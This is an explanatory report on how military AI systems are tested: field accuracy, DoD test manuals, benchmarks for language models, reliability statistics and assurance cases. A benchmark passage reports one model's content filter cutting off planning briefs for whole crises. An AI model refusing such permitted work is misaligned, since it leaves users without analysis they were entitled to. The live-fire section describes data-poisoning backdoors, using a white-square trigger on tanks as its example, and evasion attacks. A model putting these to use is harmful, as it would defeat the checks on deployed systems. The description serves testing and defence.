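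The vague warning seems a worse mistake than the delay, though the delay is the best-known part of the story. A restart took 60 to 90 seconds, and an instruction to restart every few hours would have kept the error small without new software. US commanders had also decided against attaching external data recorders because they feared these might shut the system down. The Israelis used recorders, which is how the Army learned of the problem.

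The Patriot fault was in one respect easier to handle than a fault in a machine-learning model, because engineers could find the calculation responsible and work out roughly when it would cause a failure. An endurance test before the war would probably have exposed the fault, and the Army ran one afterwards. Nobody can similarly calculate how much snow would make an image model fail.

### Measured gaps between test and field

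The clearest public case of an AI system failing like this comes from the US Air Force. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that in 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program performed well in ideal conditions, when its data came from a sensor viewing one surface-to-surface missile at an angle. When testers gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, Simpson said it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

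Simpson was more worried that the program reported 90% confidence in its answers. An image classifier typically converts its internal scores into percentages that add up to 100 across all its possible answers. It does this even when a picture resembles nothing in its training data, so "90%" may mean only that one answer scored far above the others. A crew that used this figure to decide which detections to check would have skipped many of the wrong ones.

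The case proves that a large failure is possible, but it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. Simpson gave the 25% aloud as a rough figure, and he gave no score for the original conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so nobody can tell which change caused the failure.

The most widely repeated accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven was roughly 60% accurate overall, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad weather or poor visibility. Air Force Times doesn't give the analysts' accuracy in those conditions, which is presumably lower too, so the figures don't show how much of Maven's drop is specific to the software. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Maven's first detections, in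 Somalia in 2017, were wrong more than half the time.

Much of this evidence comes from one Bloomberg reporter, Manson, whose book is the source for the Afghanistan and Philippines comparison, the false detections in Ukraine and the Somalia figure. Her work draws on hundreds of interviews, but articles that repeat it are not independent measurements.

Most results from 2025 and 2026 are descriptions without numbers. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not yet succeeded on the drones the United States was developing for a possible war with China. In demonstrations that reached the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff in 2025, Maven's algorithms could sometimes recognise a Chinese destroyer. Engineers also struggled to install the software on many different drones.

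In 2025, the Air Force tested AI tools that propose plans of attack. An official told reporters that the tools' errors were subtle, such as overlooking which sensor suits the weather. Breaking Defense (2025) contrasted this with sending tanks on air missions. The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* quoted his example of a plan that used an infrared-guided weapon under cloud, which looks reasonable to anyone who doesn't know the weapon well. The official expected later versions to make fewer of these errors, but he also expected people to keep checking the plans for the foreseeable future.

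Figures on current performance are harder to find than figures on speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from a Washington think tank, attributes a tenfold increase in the pace of targeting to computer vision and a further fivefold increase to language models, but gives no error rate. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over Maven's image work in 2023. Its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* says the software tells objects from non-objects "with high accuracy", which is too vague to compare performance in tests with performance in the field.

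Some of this information is withheld deliberately. Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests for years, as Kraus notes, and its budget is classified. There is a fair reason for the secrecy, because an enemy who knew that a detector failed in fog would move in fog. But the secrecy also means that the public evidence is several years old in a field that changes every few months, and outsiders cannot tell whether the gap has closed.

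### Do more data and newer models solve the problem?

Shelby Pierson, formerly NGA's director for analysis, argues in *Sensing the Threat* (2026) that computer vision "is mature", at least for spotting changes across wide areas and following objects over time. She blames its slow adoption on analysts' habits, unclear accountability and approval processes that freeze a model once it has passed.

When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Maven's models were not adapted to the country, to snow or to tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images, pressed companies for better algorithms and retrained the models overnight on pictures of the long Russian column near Kyiv, according to Manson (Bateman and Manson). By May, the Army's 18th Airborne Corps was often passing possible targets to Ukraine, with 267 on its busiest day. In an earlier comparison, an analyst took 40 seconds to notice a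 shepherd walking into view of a planned drone strike, while Maven detected him in the same video in less than a second.

But that retraining depended on pictures supplied by the invasion. It also helped that the column was long and in plain sight. Before a war, the right data may not exist or may not have been kept. Training one algorithm can take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and pedestrians are much easier to photograph from every angle than Russian missiles. When Maven's staff wanted to build a model to find submarines, they discovered that the hard drives on the Navy's P-8 patrol aircraft were wiped after every mission.

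Developers can fill some gaps with synthetic data, meaning artificial pictures they generate from real ones. Pictures of a known missile in fog or from above, for example, might well have helped the program Simpson described. But developers cannot do this for equipment that nobody has seen, because they have no real pictures to start from.

Judging by Pierson's own account, the technology may be mature for detecting objects but much less mature for identifying exactly what they are. An analyst may need to know only that an object is a tank, she writes, while someone choosing targets may need to distinguish a T-72 from a T-90. That takes detailed labels, which go out of date as the enemy modifies and disguises its vehicles. She warns that models trained on static datasets "risk rapid obsolescence", and that secrecy rules routinely keep developers from the data they need for retraining.

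Newer models probably cope better with odd angles and bad weather because they learn from far more varied images, so a 2026 system may not fail as badly as the one Simpson described. Better recognition helps less with the other shifts. In the calculation above, the false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of about 125 to offset the change in the mix. Nobody can tell from old recordings, however many there are, that a merchant ship's radar is now on a warship.

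A more ambitious answer is to let systems learn during the battle. *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* (Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues, 2023), a RAND study for the US Air Force, found that enemy radars and jammers now change too fast for the existing reprogramming process. It recommended working towards aircraft that can analyse an unfamiliar signal and adjust their response in flight, within seconds or minutes.

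Adapting in flight could reduce the surprise of a war reserve mode, and may be the only approach fast enough to do so, but it would make peacetime test results less reliable. When an aircraft meets a new signal, nobody can confirm whether its guess was right, and an enemy could transmit false signals to corrupt what it learns. The Department of Defense guidebook already lists rapid configuration changes among the reasons testers struggle to generalise from particular tests, and a system that adapts in flight would meet the enemy in a version that no tester had seen.

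## How are military AI systems tested before they are fielded?

Testers usually start with the model by itself, then add the equipment it runs on, the people who use it and, finally, a simulated enemy. Each addition makes the test more realistic, but also makes it more expensive and its failures harder to interpret. A model can work through a million stored images overnight, while a live exercise may give it only a few dozen chances to find a target.

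The main American rules are in the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024. It covers operational and live fire testing of AI. Live fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage a weapon does. In July 2026 the Department of War's list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still included the manual and recorded no changes to it.

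Two guidebooks from 2025 cover developmental testing. One, from February, is for AI-enabled systems. The other, from September, is the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025). Guidebooks suggest how testers can do what manuals require, according to slides from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre.

### The four datasets

The manual divides a programme's data into four sets.

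| Dataset | Purpose | Do developers see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Adjusting the model's parameters | Yes |
| Validation | Checking progress and choosing training settings | Yes |
| Test | Judging the finished model's abilities and limits | Yes, they share it with testers |
| Independent test | Judging how the finished model copes with new conditions | No |

The first three sets may all come from one source, such as a single season of patrol photographs. The independent test dataset must share no examples with them. It must represent realistic operations, and should mix familiar and unfamiliar cases and allow for faulty inputs.

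Testers withhold this set because developers can raise a score without improving the model, even if nobody cheats. Suppose developers build 20 versions of a ship classifier. Each would be right 80% of the time on an unlimited supply of pictures, and the developers try them all on the same 400. Luck alone will spread the scores, with a standard deviation of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02

or two percentage points. The best of 20 such scores will on average be nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the true figure, so the winning version will appear to be about 84% accurate. On pictures that played no part in the choice, it will fall back to about 80%. This calculation treats the versions' errors as independent. Real versions tend to share mistakes, which shrinks the effect, but developers may also try hundreds of versions, which enlarges it.

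An independent test set gradually loses value if testers tell developers which pictures the model got wrong, because developers can then fix those particular cases. The Department of Defense expects the set to grow over time and requires programmes to appoint a "trusted agent" to help maintain the test data. Testers also need to see the training data to confirm that it does not overlap with the test data. The manual therefore tells test organisations to seek access to the training data when the government writes its contracts. A government that has bought only a finished model may have no right to see that data.

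Each test strategy must also include the developers' data cards and model cards. If a data card shows that aircraft took every picture between May and August, testers know to check how the system performs in snow. The Department of Defense recommends that data cards also record the original reason for collecting the data and which examples are synthetic. Because developers write the cards themselves, testers can use them to identify possible weaknesses but not to rule any out.

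### The model alone

In the first stage, testers give the model stored examples and count its right and wrong answers. The manual names three basic measures. Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right, precision is the share of alarms that are right, and recall is the share of real targets that the model finds.

These measures can move in opposite directions, so a programme that reports only accuracy can miss a fall in precision. When targets became rare in the earlier calculation, the detector's precision fell from 96% to 15%, but its accuracy rose from 97% to 99% because it was right about the many objects that were not targets.

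A contract can also reward the wrong measure. The Department of Defense gives the hypothetical example of a chemical detector whose makers earn more if it catches every attack. They would train it to avoid missing attacks even if it raised many false alarms, which could make it unusable. If the detector sampled the air every five minutes, a false-alarm rate of 5% would mean about 14 false alarms a day, and soldiers would have to get their masks each time.

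Average scores also hide abrupt changes in performance between similar conditions. Engineers can measure an aircraft at a few speeds and altitudes and estimate how it behaves in between, because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly. A machine-learning model might recognise a tank from 20 and 40 degrees above the horizon but miss it from 30. The guidebook warns that standard statistical designs, which assume smooth changes between test points, tend to make these systems look more predictable than they are.

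One recommendation is to measure worst-case performance separately, by searching for failures. A search program can alter an image slightly, check whether the model's confidence has dropped, and keep the changes that bring the model closer to a mistake. For some models, mathematicians can also prove an upper limit on the error within a defined range of inputs.

Testing a model alone on stored images is cheap and easy to repeat, and testers know that no other component caused the model's errors. But these tests do not reproduce a vibrating camera, a slow data link or an operator who ignores the model's answer.

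### The model inside the system

Engineers next install the model on the equipment it will run on. A small drone has less computing power and cooling capacity than a data centre, so engineers often compress the model by storing its parameters with fewer digits. The manual tells testers to consider the effects of compression, because the compressed model differs slightly from the one that passed the first stage.

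Parts that work separately can also fail when combined. The Department of Defense recommends adding components gradually and testing after each step. This makes it easier to tell which addition caused a new fault.

Some designs use runtime assurance, in which a monitor switches to a simpler controller when the AI seems unreliable. This can make a vehicle safer, but testers must also check that the monitor detects problems in time, that switching does not destabilise a moving vehicle, and that the simpler controller can control it adequately.

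By the end of this stage, testers should know whether the system meets its specification on its own hardware, but they may still have little idea whether an ordinary crew can use it.

### The system with its crew

An accurate system can still make a crew worse at its job if the crew trusts it too much or spends more time checking its answers than it saves. The manual requires testers to examine how well users can predict and interpret what the system does, and whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react soon enough to prevent harm.

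The February 2025 guidebook recommends tests for 13 aspects of working with AI. One is whether users' trust is "calibrated", meaning that they rely on the system as much as its performance justifies. Suppose a crew accepts 95% of the software's identifications in all weather. That may be reasonable on clear days, when 95% are right, but not in fog, when only 60% are. Testers can detect the problem only by measuring both the crew's reliance and the software's accuracy in each condition.

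The guidebook also advises testers to use representative troops when judging the quality of training, not engineers, contractors or specially chosen "golden" crews, and to include sudden increases in workload. It acknowledges that no ready-made measure exists for two of the 13 aspects: how the system's explanations affect users' decisions, and what unexpected behaviour arises when people and machines interact.

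Crew tests probably overestimate how vigilant crews will be in the field. People in a trial know someone is watching them, and they have usually just finished training. After six months of mostly correct answers from the software, the same crew may check it less carefully.

### Trials against a simulated enemy

In the last stage, the crew and system carry out a mission against an opponent. The manual calls for a mix of live, virtual and constructive testing. In live tests, real people use real equipment. In virtual tests, real people use simulators. In constructive tests, a computer simulates both the people and the equipment. A force might fly two real aircraft while a simulation adds 30 enemy aircraft to the pilots' screens. Simulation lets testers repeat a scenario exactly or try conditions too rare or dangerous to stage.

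A simulation contains only what its builders put into it. If it shows fog as an even grey layer, a model may do well in the simulator but badly in real fog, which is patchy. The manual therefore requires programmes to check how accurately the simulation represents the system and its surroundings. The obvious way to do this is to compare simulated results with results from some live tests.

The opponent may also attack the AI itself, and the manual requires live fire testing to include data poisoning and evasion. Data poisoning means tampering with the data that developers use to train or test a model. An attacker could add photographs of tanks with a small white square on the turret, all labelled "truck". The model might then recognise ordinary tanks but miss those with the square. It could still score highly on the independent test dataset, because none of the tanks there would have the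 square. Testers can instead poison a copy of the training data and see whether the programme's checks find the false labels.

An evasion attack changes what the sensor receives and requires no access to the training data. An attacker might paint a launcher in a pattern that causes the model to classify it as a bus. Testers can search for such patterns by computer, but they also need to try the most effective ones on real vehicles, since a pattern that works in a stored picture may fail when the camera moves.

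The manual also lists interrogation and extraction, in which an attacker questions a system or recovers information from it. It covers all these attacks in a single line and sets no minimum number of attempts or pass mark. A team could probably satisfy the wording by trying a few well-known attacks, which would be weak evidence that the system could withstand an enemy who has spent years developing new ones.

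### Vehicles without an operator

Crew tests are less useful for an uncrewed vehicle that nobody continuously controls. The Department of Defense points out that this lack of continuous control shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester. It also warns that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, a tester cannot measure whether a vehicle meets the requirement "avoid civilian boats" until somebody specifies a distance, a speed and a type of boat.

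The September 2025 guidebook recommends several ways to reduce the risk. Testers can first try the software on a surrogate platform, such as a cheaper vehicle whose loss would matter less. They can record what the software perceived and decided, as well as what the vehicle did, so that they can trace an accident to its cause. Officials can also certify a vehicle for particular tasks, much as a pilot qualifies for one kind of flying at a time. This seems especially sensible for a system that patrols well but has never been shown to choose a target safely.

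### What the rules leave out

Manual 5000.101 concentrates on supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples, because test procedures for it are the most mature. The manual does not apply to reinforcement learning or generative AI. The department promised to update it once procedures for the other methods matured, but had not done so by July 2026.

The guidebooks offer little help with testing language models. The autonomous systems guidebook excludes decision aids that do not physically act, and the AI-enabled systems guidebook leaves most of its advice on generative AI to a later edition. A language model that advises a commander therefore falls outside two of the three documents and is covered only briefly in the third. The department's general rules on operational testing presumably still apply, but they were not written for a model that can attempt almost any task.

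The armed forces are already using AI systems without waiting for better procedures. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System in the war with Iran. In August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to an internal portal that already offered Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

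### Tests of language models for defence

In one of the department's early tests, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office worked with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence on red-teaming, in which people deliberately look for ways to make a system fail. They tested language models for summarising clinical notes and running a medical advice chatbot. The exercise found more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, according to Defense One's *800-plus 'potential vulnerabilities and biases' may afflict AI-infused medical services* (2025).

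That total is hard to interpret because it depends on how long people searched and what they counted as a separate problem. Fox's *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* describes a plan to turn the findings into reusable test datasets. The plan may prove more valuable than the total, because testers could put the same questions to each new model and compare the answers.

Most of the later published results come from companies and universities. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero et al., 2026), led by the company Scale AI, is a detailed test of mission analysis, the step in which a military staff works out what problem it faces before anyone proposes a solution. It gave 20 language models ten invented crises, each with ten to twelve documents that were partly incomplete or contradictory. Each model had to write a brief of up to 3,000 words. Another language model marked the briefs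 against 1,257 requirements, including mistakes to avoid, that military planning experts wrote.

The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, got 62% of the items right. As a group, the models made 58% of the required points when a single document stated the answer, 49% when they had to combine facts, and 33% when they had to infer the answer. About six in ten failures were omissions, which are harder for an officer to catch than wrong sentences because noticing them requires knowing the situation well. A typical brief also contained about four of the listed mistakes, such as presenting an uncertain judgement as fact.

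Some models refused the task. The content filter on Claude Fable 5.1 cut off every brief for one crisis and four out of five for another. A headquarters that relied on such a model would need to discover this before a war, and a test on a few harmless examples would not reveal it.

No human staff wrote briefs for the study, so 62% may be better or worse than a real headquarters would manage. The human experts who checked the marking agreed with one another only moderately, which limits the precision of any score. The study's weighted score also treats mistakes too leniently. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues describe the worst mistakes as ones that "partial credit must not offset", but each loses a model nine points, which it can regain by meeting one critical requirement.

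Other researchers have tested whether models follow the law. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and Zhang, 2026) gave 21 commercial models 519 prompts based on the law of war, rules of engagement and US military ethics rules, and found "critical gaps". *WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, with the names removed. The leading closed models mostly complied with international humanitarian law, but violation rates approached 70% for small models that can run on battlefield hardware.

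The researchers chose dilemmas in which the best military option might be illegal, so the 70% figure does not predict how often these models would recommend a crime in ordinary use, and the comparison between models is more informative. Performance also fell sharply when the researchers compressed models to four bits per parameter or removed information from the scenarios. A good result for a large model in a data centre is therefore poor evidence that a small or compressed model will perform well on a vehicle. Asking models to set out their reasoning before answering reduced violations.

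Extra training on military material can improve a model's military knowledge. *SALUTE* (2026) compared a small model adapted for defence with the general-purpose models it came from, and the adapted model did better on all eight groups of questions about doctrine and news. That is useful for a reference tool, but answering questions about doctrine is easier than applying it in a confusing crisis.

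Public tests are a poor substitute for an independent test dataset. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wrote new scenarios so that no model could have seen the text, but then published them with the marking scheme, so developers can now train on both. Li and colleagues checked whether models had memorised their historical cases, but their more rigorous check needs technical data that only open models provide.

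The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes replacing the department's vendor-led pilots with a formal programme. The programme would include safety thresholds for purchases, red-teaming before deployment and a shared repository of tests. This would make results easier to compare, provided the repository kept some tests secret from vendors.

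### The DASH experiments

The US Air Force has compared AI tools with military staff on the same planning problems. It ran three experiments in 2025, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). After the first, it reported that AI had made planning seven times as fast without adding mistakes.

The second, DASH-2, took place at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Software teams had two weeks to build tools that proposed ways to strike a set of targets with the available aircraft and weapons. Staff using traditional methods produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). That is about 400 times as many plans per minute, but some of the AI plans would not have worked because of subtle errors like the sensor mistake in the previous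 section. Major General Robert Claude, who disclosed the errors, did not say how common they were. He blamed them partly on the two-week deadline and said a real system would take longer to build.

A press release a few days earlier had been more positive. According to The War Zone, it quoted a colonel's claim that DASH-2 had proved human-machine teaming was "no longer theoretical".

Generating plans faster also creates more work for the people who check them. According to the Department of War, two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. An officer who spent one minute on each of 6,000 plans would need 100 hours. A planning tool is useful only if it puts good plans near the top of the list, so testers need to measure how well it ranks plans as well as how many it produces.

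In September 2025, DASH-3 compared AI tools from six companies with military personnel from the United States, Canada and Britain. They had an hour to solve problems that ranged from planning an airstrike to protecting a disabled Navy vessel. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reported that AI systems produced plans in under a minute and that 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met that standard. The organisers observed no hallucinations (invented information).

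Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the staff under stress (*Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*, 2026). He said most participants knew air operations but had to plan for other domains too, and one had only two years' training. They also worked with unclassified approximations of their usual networks and data. The 48% therefore probably understates how well an experienced staff would do on its normal work.

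The 97% probably overstates how well a typical tool would do. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted the data, adjusted the spreadsheets and translated the text into a form its software could use. The result reflects its engineers' preparation as well as the software, and a headquarters in a crisis might have nobody to do that work. Breaking Defense gives no scores for the other five tools. Picking the best of six after seeing the results also overstates how good the winner is, for the same reason as picking the best of 20 ship classifiers, so a second trial with new problems would give a fairer figure.

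DASH-3's headline figures compare people with machines, but an air force deciding whether to buy a tool needs to know how much the tool improves its own staff's planning. The evaluators also judged plans "viable" on paper, and an enemy might have defeated some of the plans they approved. Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out.

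## How much testing is enough?

No amount of testing can show that a system will never fail, so officials have to decide how reliable it must be and how certain they want to be that it meets that standard. The National Academies asked what level of testing is "necessary and sufficient" for the US Air Force's AI, and expected the answer to differ considerably from the one for other systems. If every trial ends in a clear success or failure, a short calculation gives part of the answer.

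### Trials without a failure

Let R be the reliability that testers want to show, meaning the probability that the system succeeds in any one trial. If the trials are independent, a system with exactly this reliability will succeed n times in a row with probability Rⁿ, and a worse system will do so less often. Rⁿ is therefore the greatest risk that a system below the standard passes by luck. If testers want confidence C, they set this risk equal to 1 − C and solve for n:

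Rⁿ = 1 − C

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

In an example from Jose (2023), showing 90% reliability with 90% confidence takes 22 trials without a failure. Showing 99% reliability with 95% confidence takes ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) = 298.1, rounded up to 299 trials without a failure. Showing 99.9% reliability at the same confidence takes 2,995. Here, 95% confidence means that a system below the standard would pass at most 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95% chance of meeting the standard.

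If testers allow one failure, they need more trials, because a poor system can then pass with either no failures or one failure on any of the n trials. The possibility of one failure adds n × (1 − R) × Rⁿ⁻¹ to the probability of passing, so testers have to increase n until the total is below 5% again.

| Reliability to show, with 95% confidence | Trials if none may fail | Trials if one may fail |
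|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

A good system is more likely to fail the shorter test. A system that is 99.9% reliable has about a 26% chance of failing the 299-trial test, which allows no failures, but only an 8% chance of failing the 473-trial test, which allows one. Testers have to choose between the two plans before they start. If they plan 299 trials, see one failure and then extend the test to 473, their real confidence is about 92%. If developers retrain the model after a failure, the earlier successes came from a different model.

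### Conditions multiply

A ship-recognition model might face three levels each of light, weather, sea state, viewing angle and distance. That makes 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so running 299 trials in each would take 72,657 trials. If patrol aircraft photographed 20 suitable ships a day, and the right conditions always turned up when needed, collecting the pictures would take about ten years. A sixth factor with three levels would triple the total.

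Testers could instead draw 299 pictures at random from the mix of conditions they expect. If the model labelled them all correctly, this would show 99% reliability on average over that mix, but the model could still fail every time in one combination of conditions. Suppose it does, and the 243 combinations are equally common. The model is still right more than 99.5% of the time, and there is about a 29% chance that none of the 299 pictures shows that combination. An enemy who discovered the weakness could wait for those conditions.

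Combinatorial testing is a compromise between these two approaches. Its users rely on the observation that most software faults appear when only a few factors coincide. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) cites studies in which tests of every combination of two to four inputs could find more than 90% of software failures. For pairs, testers need a covering array, which is a list of tests in which every level of each factor appears at least once with every level of every other factor. Colbourn, Kéri and colleagues (2010), in *Covering and radius-covering arrays*, showed that 11 tests are enough for five factors with three levels each. One such list for the ship model is:

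| Test | Light | Weather | Sea | View | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Calm | Side | Near |
| 2 | Day | Haze | Moderate | Bow | Far |
| 3 | Night | Clear | Moderate | Bow | Medium |
| 4 | Dusk | Rain | Calm | Bow | Medium |
| 5 | Dusk | Haze | Rough | Side | Medium |
| 6 | Dusk | Haze | Moderate | Stern | Near |
| 7 | Day | Rain | Rough | Stern | Medium |
| 8 | Dusk | Clear | Rough | Stern | Far |
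| 9 | Night | Haze | Calm | Stern | Far |
| 10 | Night | Rain | Moderate | Side | Far |
| 11 | Night | Rain | Rough | Bow | Near |

The more factors there are, the more tests pairwise coverage avoids. According to Colbourn and colleagues, 12 tests can cover all pairs of values for seven factors with three values each, compared with 2,187 tests for every full combination.

The 11 tests leave out 232 of the 243 full combinations and 160 of the 270 possible groups of three levels. For example, they include haze at dusk, distant ships at dusk and distant ships in haze, but no test combines all three, so a model that failed only on distant ships in haze at dusk would pass every test.

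Machine learning weakens the method in other ways. Ordinary software usually repeats its mistake when the same conditions recur, so one trial per row may be enough. A model may recognise one frigate in haze and miss the next, so each row needs many pictures. At 299 pictures per row, the total is 3,289, which is far below 72,657 but too many for a quick check. Testers must also divide continuous factors such as distance into levels, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out, and a model can fail at a distance between two tested levels.

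The same idea may be more useful for inspecting data. Testers can list the combinations in a test set and see which are missing. NIST's *Combinatorial Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* describes a project by the US standards agency and Virginia Tech to develop measures of this coverage, and staff from the Pentagon's operational testing office attended its first workshop. Engineers often judge tests of ordinary software by how much of the code they run, but testers learn little about a trained model that way. NIST notes that coverage of the inputs may be the only way to judge whether tests of an autonomous system are adequate.

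Slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, describe a model that detects aircraft in images. A version trained on 21,151 images of Southern California did worse on images of Northern California, but a version trained on 10,849 northern images did no worse on southern ones. To explain this, researchers looked for combinations of image features that one set contained and the other lacked. If a navy had some images from a sea where it expects to fight, it could compare them with its training images in the same way.

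### What the numbers assume

The formula for trials without failure requires the trials to be independent, and photographs often aren't. If a test uses 300 pictures, ten each of 30 ships, and the model tends to get all the pictures of a given ship right or all of them wrong, the test is worth only about 30 trials. With 95% confidence, 30 successes show roughly 90% reliability, while 300 independent successes would show about 99%. Testers therefore need to count ships, places and days as well as pictures.

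The formula also requires the trials to be a fair sample of real use. War breaks this assumption most seriously, because of distribution shift and because an enemy chooses the conditions. If a model fails on 1% of peacetime pictures, and all of those failures involve ships with canvas over their masts, an enemy could cover its own ships' masts with canvas. The failure rate on those ships could then approach 100%. Running more peacetime trials would only give a more precise estimate of how well the model works in peacetime.

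War can also make many systems fail at once. If each of 100 drones has a 1% chance of failing and the failures are independent, on average one drone will fail. But IDA, a research institute that advises the Pentagon, warns that machines with the same design and training are likely to have identical failure modes, possibly across a whole force at once. If all 100 drones run the same model, a deception that fools one may fool them all. A commander who planned to lose one drone could lose all 100 within an hour, because the 1% failure rate from testing doesn't measure how likely the drones are to fail together.

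### What simulation adds

Simulation makes it practical to run more trials. A computer can place a virtual frigate in all 243 combinations overnight, then search between the levels for conditions where the model fails. A Defense Science Board study, quoted in the Department of Defense's guidebook, recommended simulating thousands of cases, then running live tests to check that the simulation matches reality at the extremes.

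The Department of Defense warns that machine-learning models are especially vulnerable to anything a simulation leaves out, because they can react to details that people would consider irrelevant. Slight differences in the timing of sensor data can also matter. The most faithful simulations run the system's actual software on the intended computer, so the government needs to have bought the rights to use that software and needs people who can keep the simulation up to date with it.

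A separate manual, the Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.102* (2024), sets procedures for verifying, validating and accrediting simulations that support operational tests. (Accreditation is an official decision that a simulation is good enough for a particular use.)

Average scores alone can mislead testers who compare a simulator with live tests. Suppose a navy photographs 200 ships, rebuilds all 200 scenes in a simulator, and finds that the model misses 20 ships in the photographs and 20 in the simulated scenes. If only two ships are missed in both, the overlap is no more than chance would produce (20 × 20 / 200 = 2). The simulator then doesn't help testers predict which scenes will cause trouble, even though its average is right for these 200, and that average could be badly wrong in new conditions.

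Validation also works only near conditions for which live data exist. The Department of Defense says that existing methods cannot validate a simulation in regions with no live data if the system's behaviour there may change abruptly. Unfortunately, these include many of the wartime conditions for which testers most want a simulator. In *The Pentagon’s Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), who have both directed the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E), favour much greater use of simulation. But they say that, with current technology and budgets, it cannot fully replace real-world trials. DOT&E says that operational tests "routinely reveal" new vulnerabilities and failure modes, which is a good reason to keep running them.

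### What mathematical proof adds

Formal methods use mathematics to show that software has a stated property for every input in a defined range, including untested ones. In principle, such a proof is much stronger evidence than 299 successful tests. An engineer could try to prove, for instance, that changing the brightness of any pixel in a given picture by up to 2% will never change the model's label.

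Formal methods can only prove a property that someone has written down exactly. That is easy for "the label stays the same when the brightness changes slightly", but not for "the model recognises frigates", because nobody has an equation for which arrangements of pixels show a frigate. Formal methods can thus show that a model's answer is stable even when that answer is wrong.

Formal methods are also limited by the size of the network. The Department of Defense cites a tool called Neurify that verified safety properties of a network with 10,000 neurons, and notes that language models are orders of magnitude larger. Most formal methods also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, as the Patriot's clock did, so a proof may not hold for the network as it runs on a computer.

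Formal methods are probably most useful in a military AI system when applied to the ordinary software around the model. A simple monitor that stops a drone from leaving a permitted area has clear rules and relatively little code, so engineers may be able to prove that it follows those rules whatever the model does. But the proof would depend on accurate position data, which GPS jamming could deprive the drone of.

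### Putting the evidence into an argument

A programme may end up with a statistical test, a simulation, a crew trial and a proof, each covering something different. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the whole system. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, a 2025 paper by Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, sets out a method for building one. Several of them work in the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

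In their framework, the top-level claim for every system is that, while it operates within its defined scope, it will achieve its intended outcomes without "unacceptable risks" throughout its life. In the first phase, developers describe the mission, the system and its foreseeable misuse, then break the claim into smaller ones and decide what evidence each needs. In the second phase, they test, fix problems and test again until reviewers accept the case. The third phase lasts as long as the system is in use, because the case stops being valid if the system changes or leaves its scope.

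Kapusta and colleagues argue that a single assurance case can expose faults that separate reviews miss, even if each review meets its own standards. For example, a security team might test a robot's software for familiar weaknesses without trying images designed to fool the robot's AI model. A safety board might then approve the mechanical parts without knowing that such an image could cause a dangerous manoeuvre.

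In a small assurance case for the ship-recognition system, the main claim might be that the software will help crews on patrol in home waters identify ships faster, without an unacceptable risk of mistaking a merchant ship for a warship. Four smaller claims could support it.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The model labels at least 99% of ships on patrol correctly | 299 independent test pictures without an error |
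| It works as well on the aircraft as in the laboratory | Test flights with the real camera and computer |
| Crews notice most wrong labels | A trial with ordinary crews |
| The navy will notice if performance falls | A monitoring plan, with a minimum score and an officer who must act on it |

The first row is the weakest, because its claim about ships on patrol rests on test pictures. To score a picture, analysts need to know what ship it shows, so they probably left out the ships they couldn't identify. Those are likely to be the hardest for the model too. If they make up 10% of sightings, and the model gets half of them right and 99% of the rest, its real reliability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. Also, none of the ships in the pictures were trying to hide.

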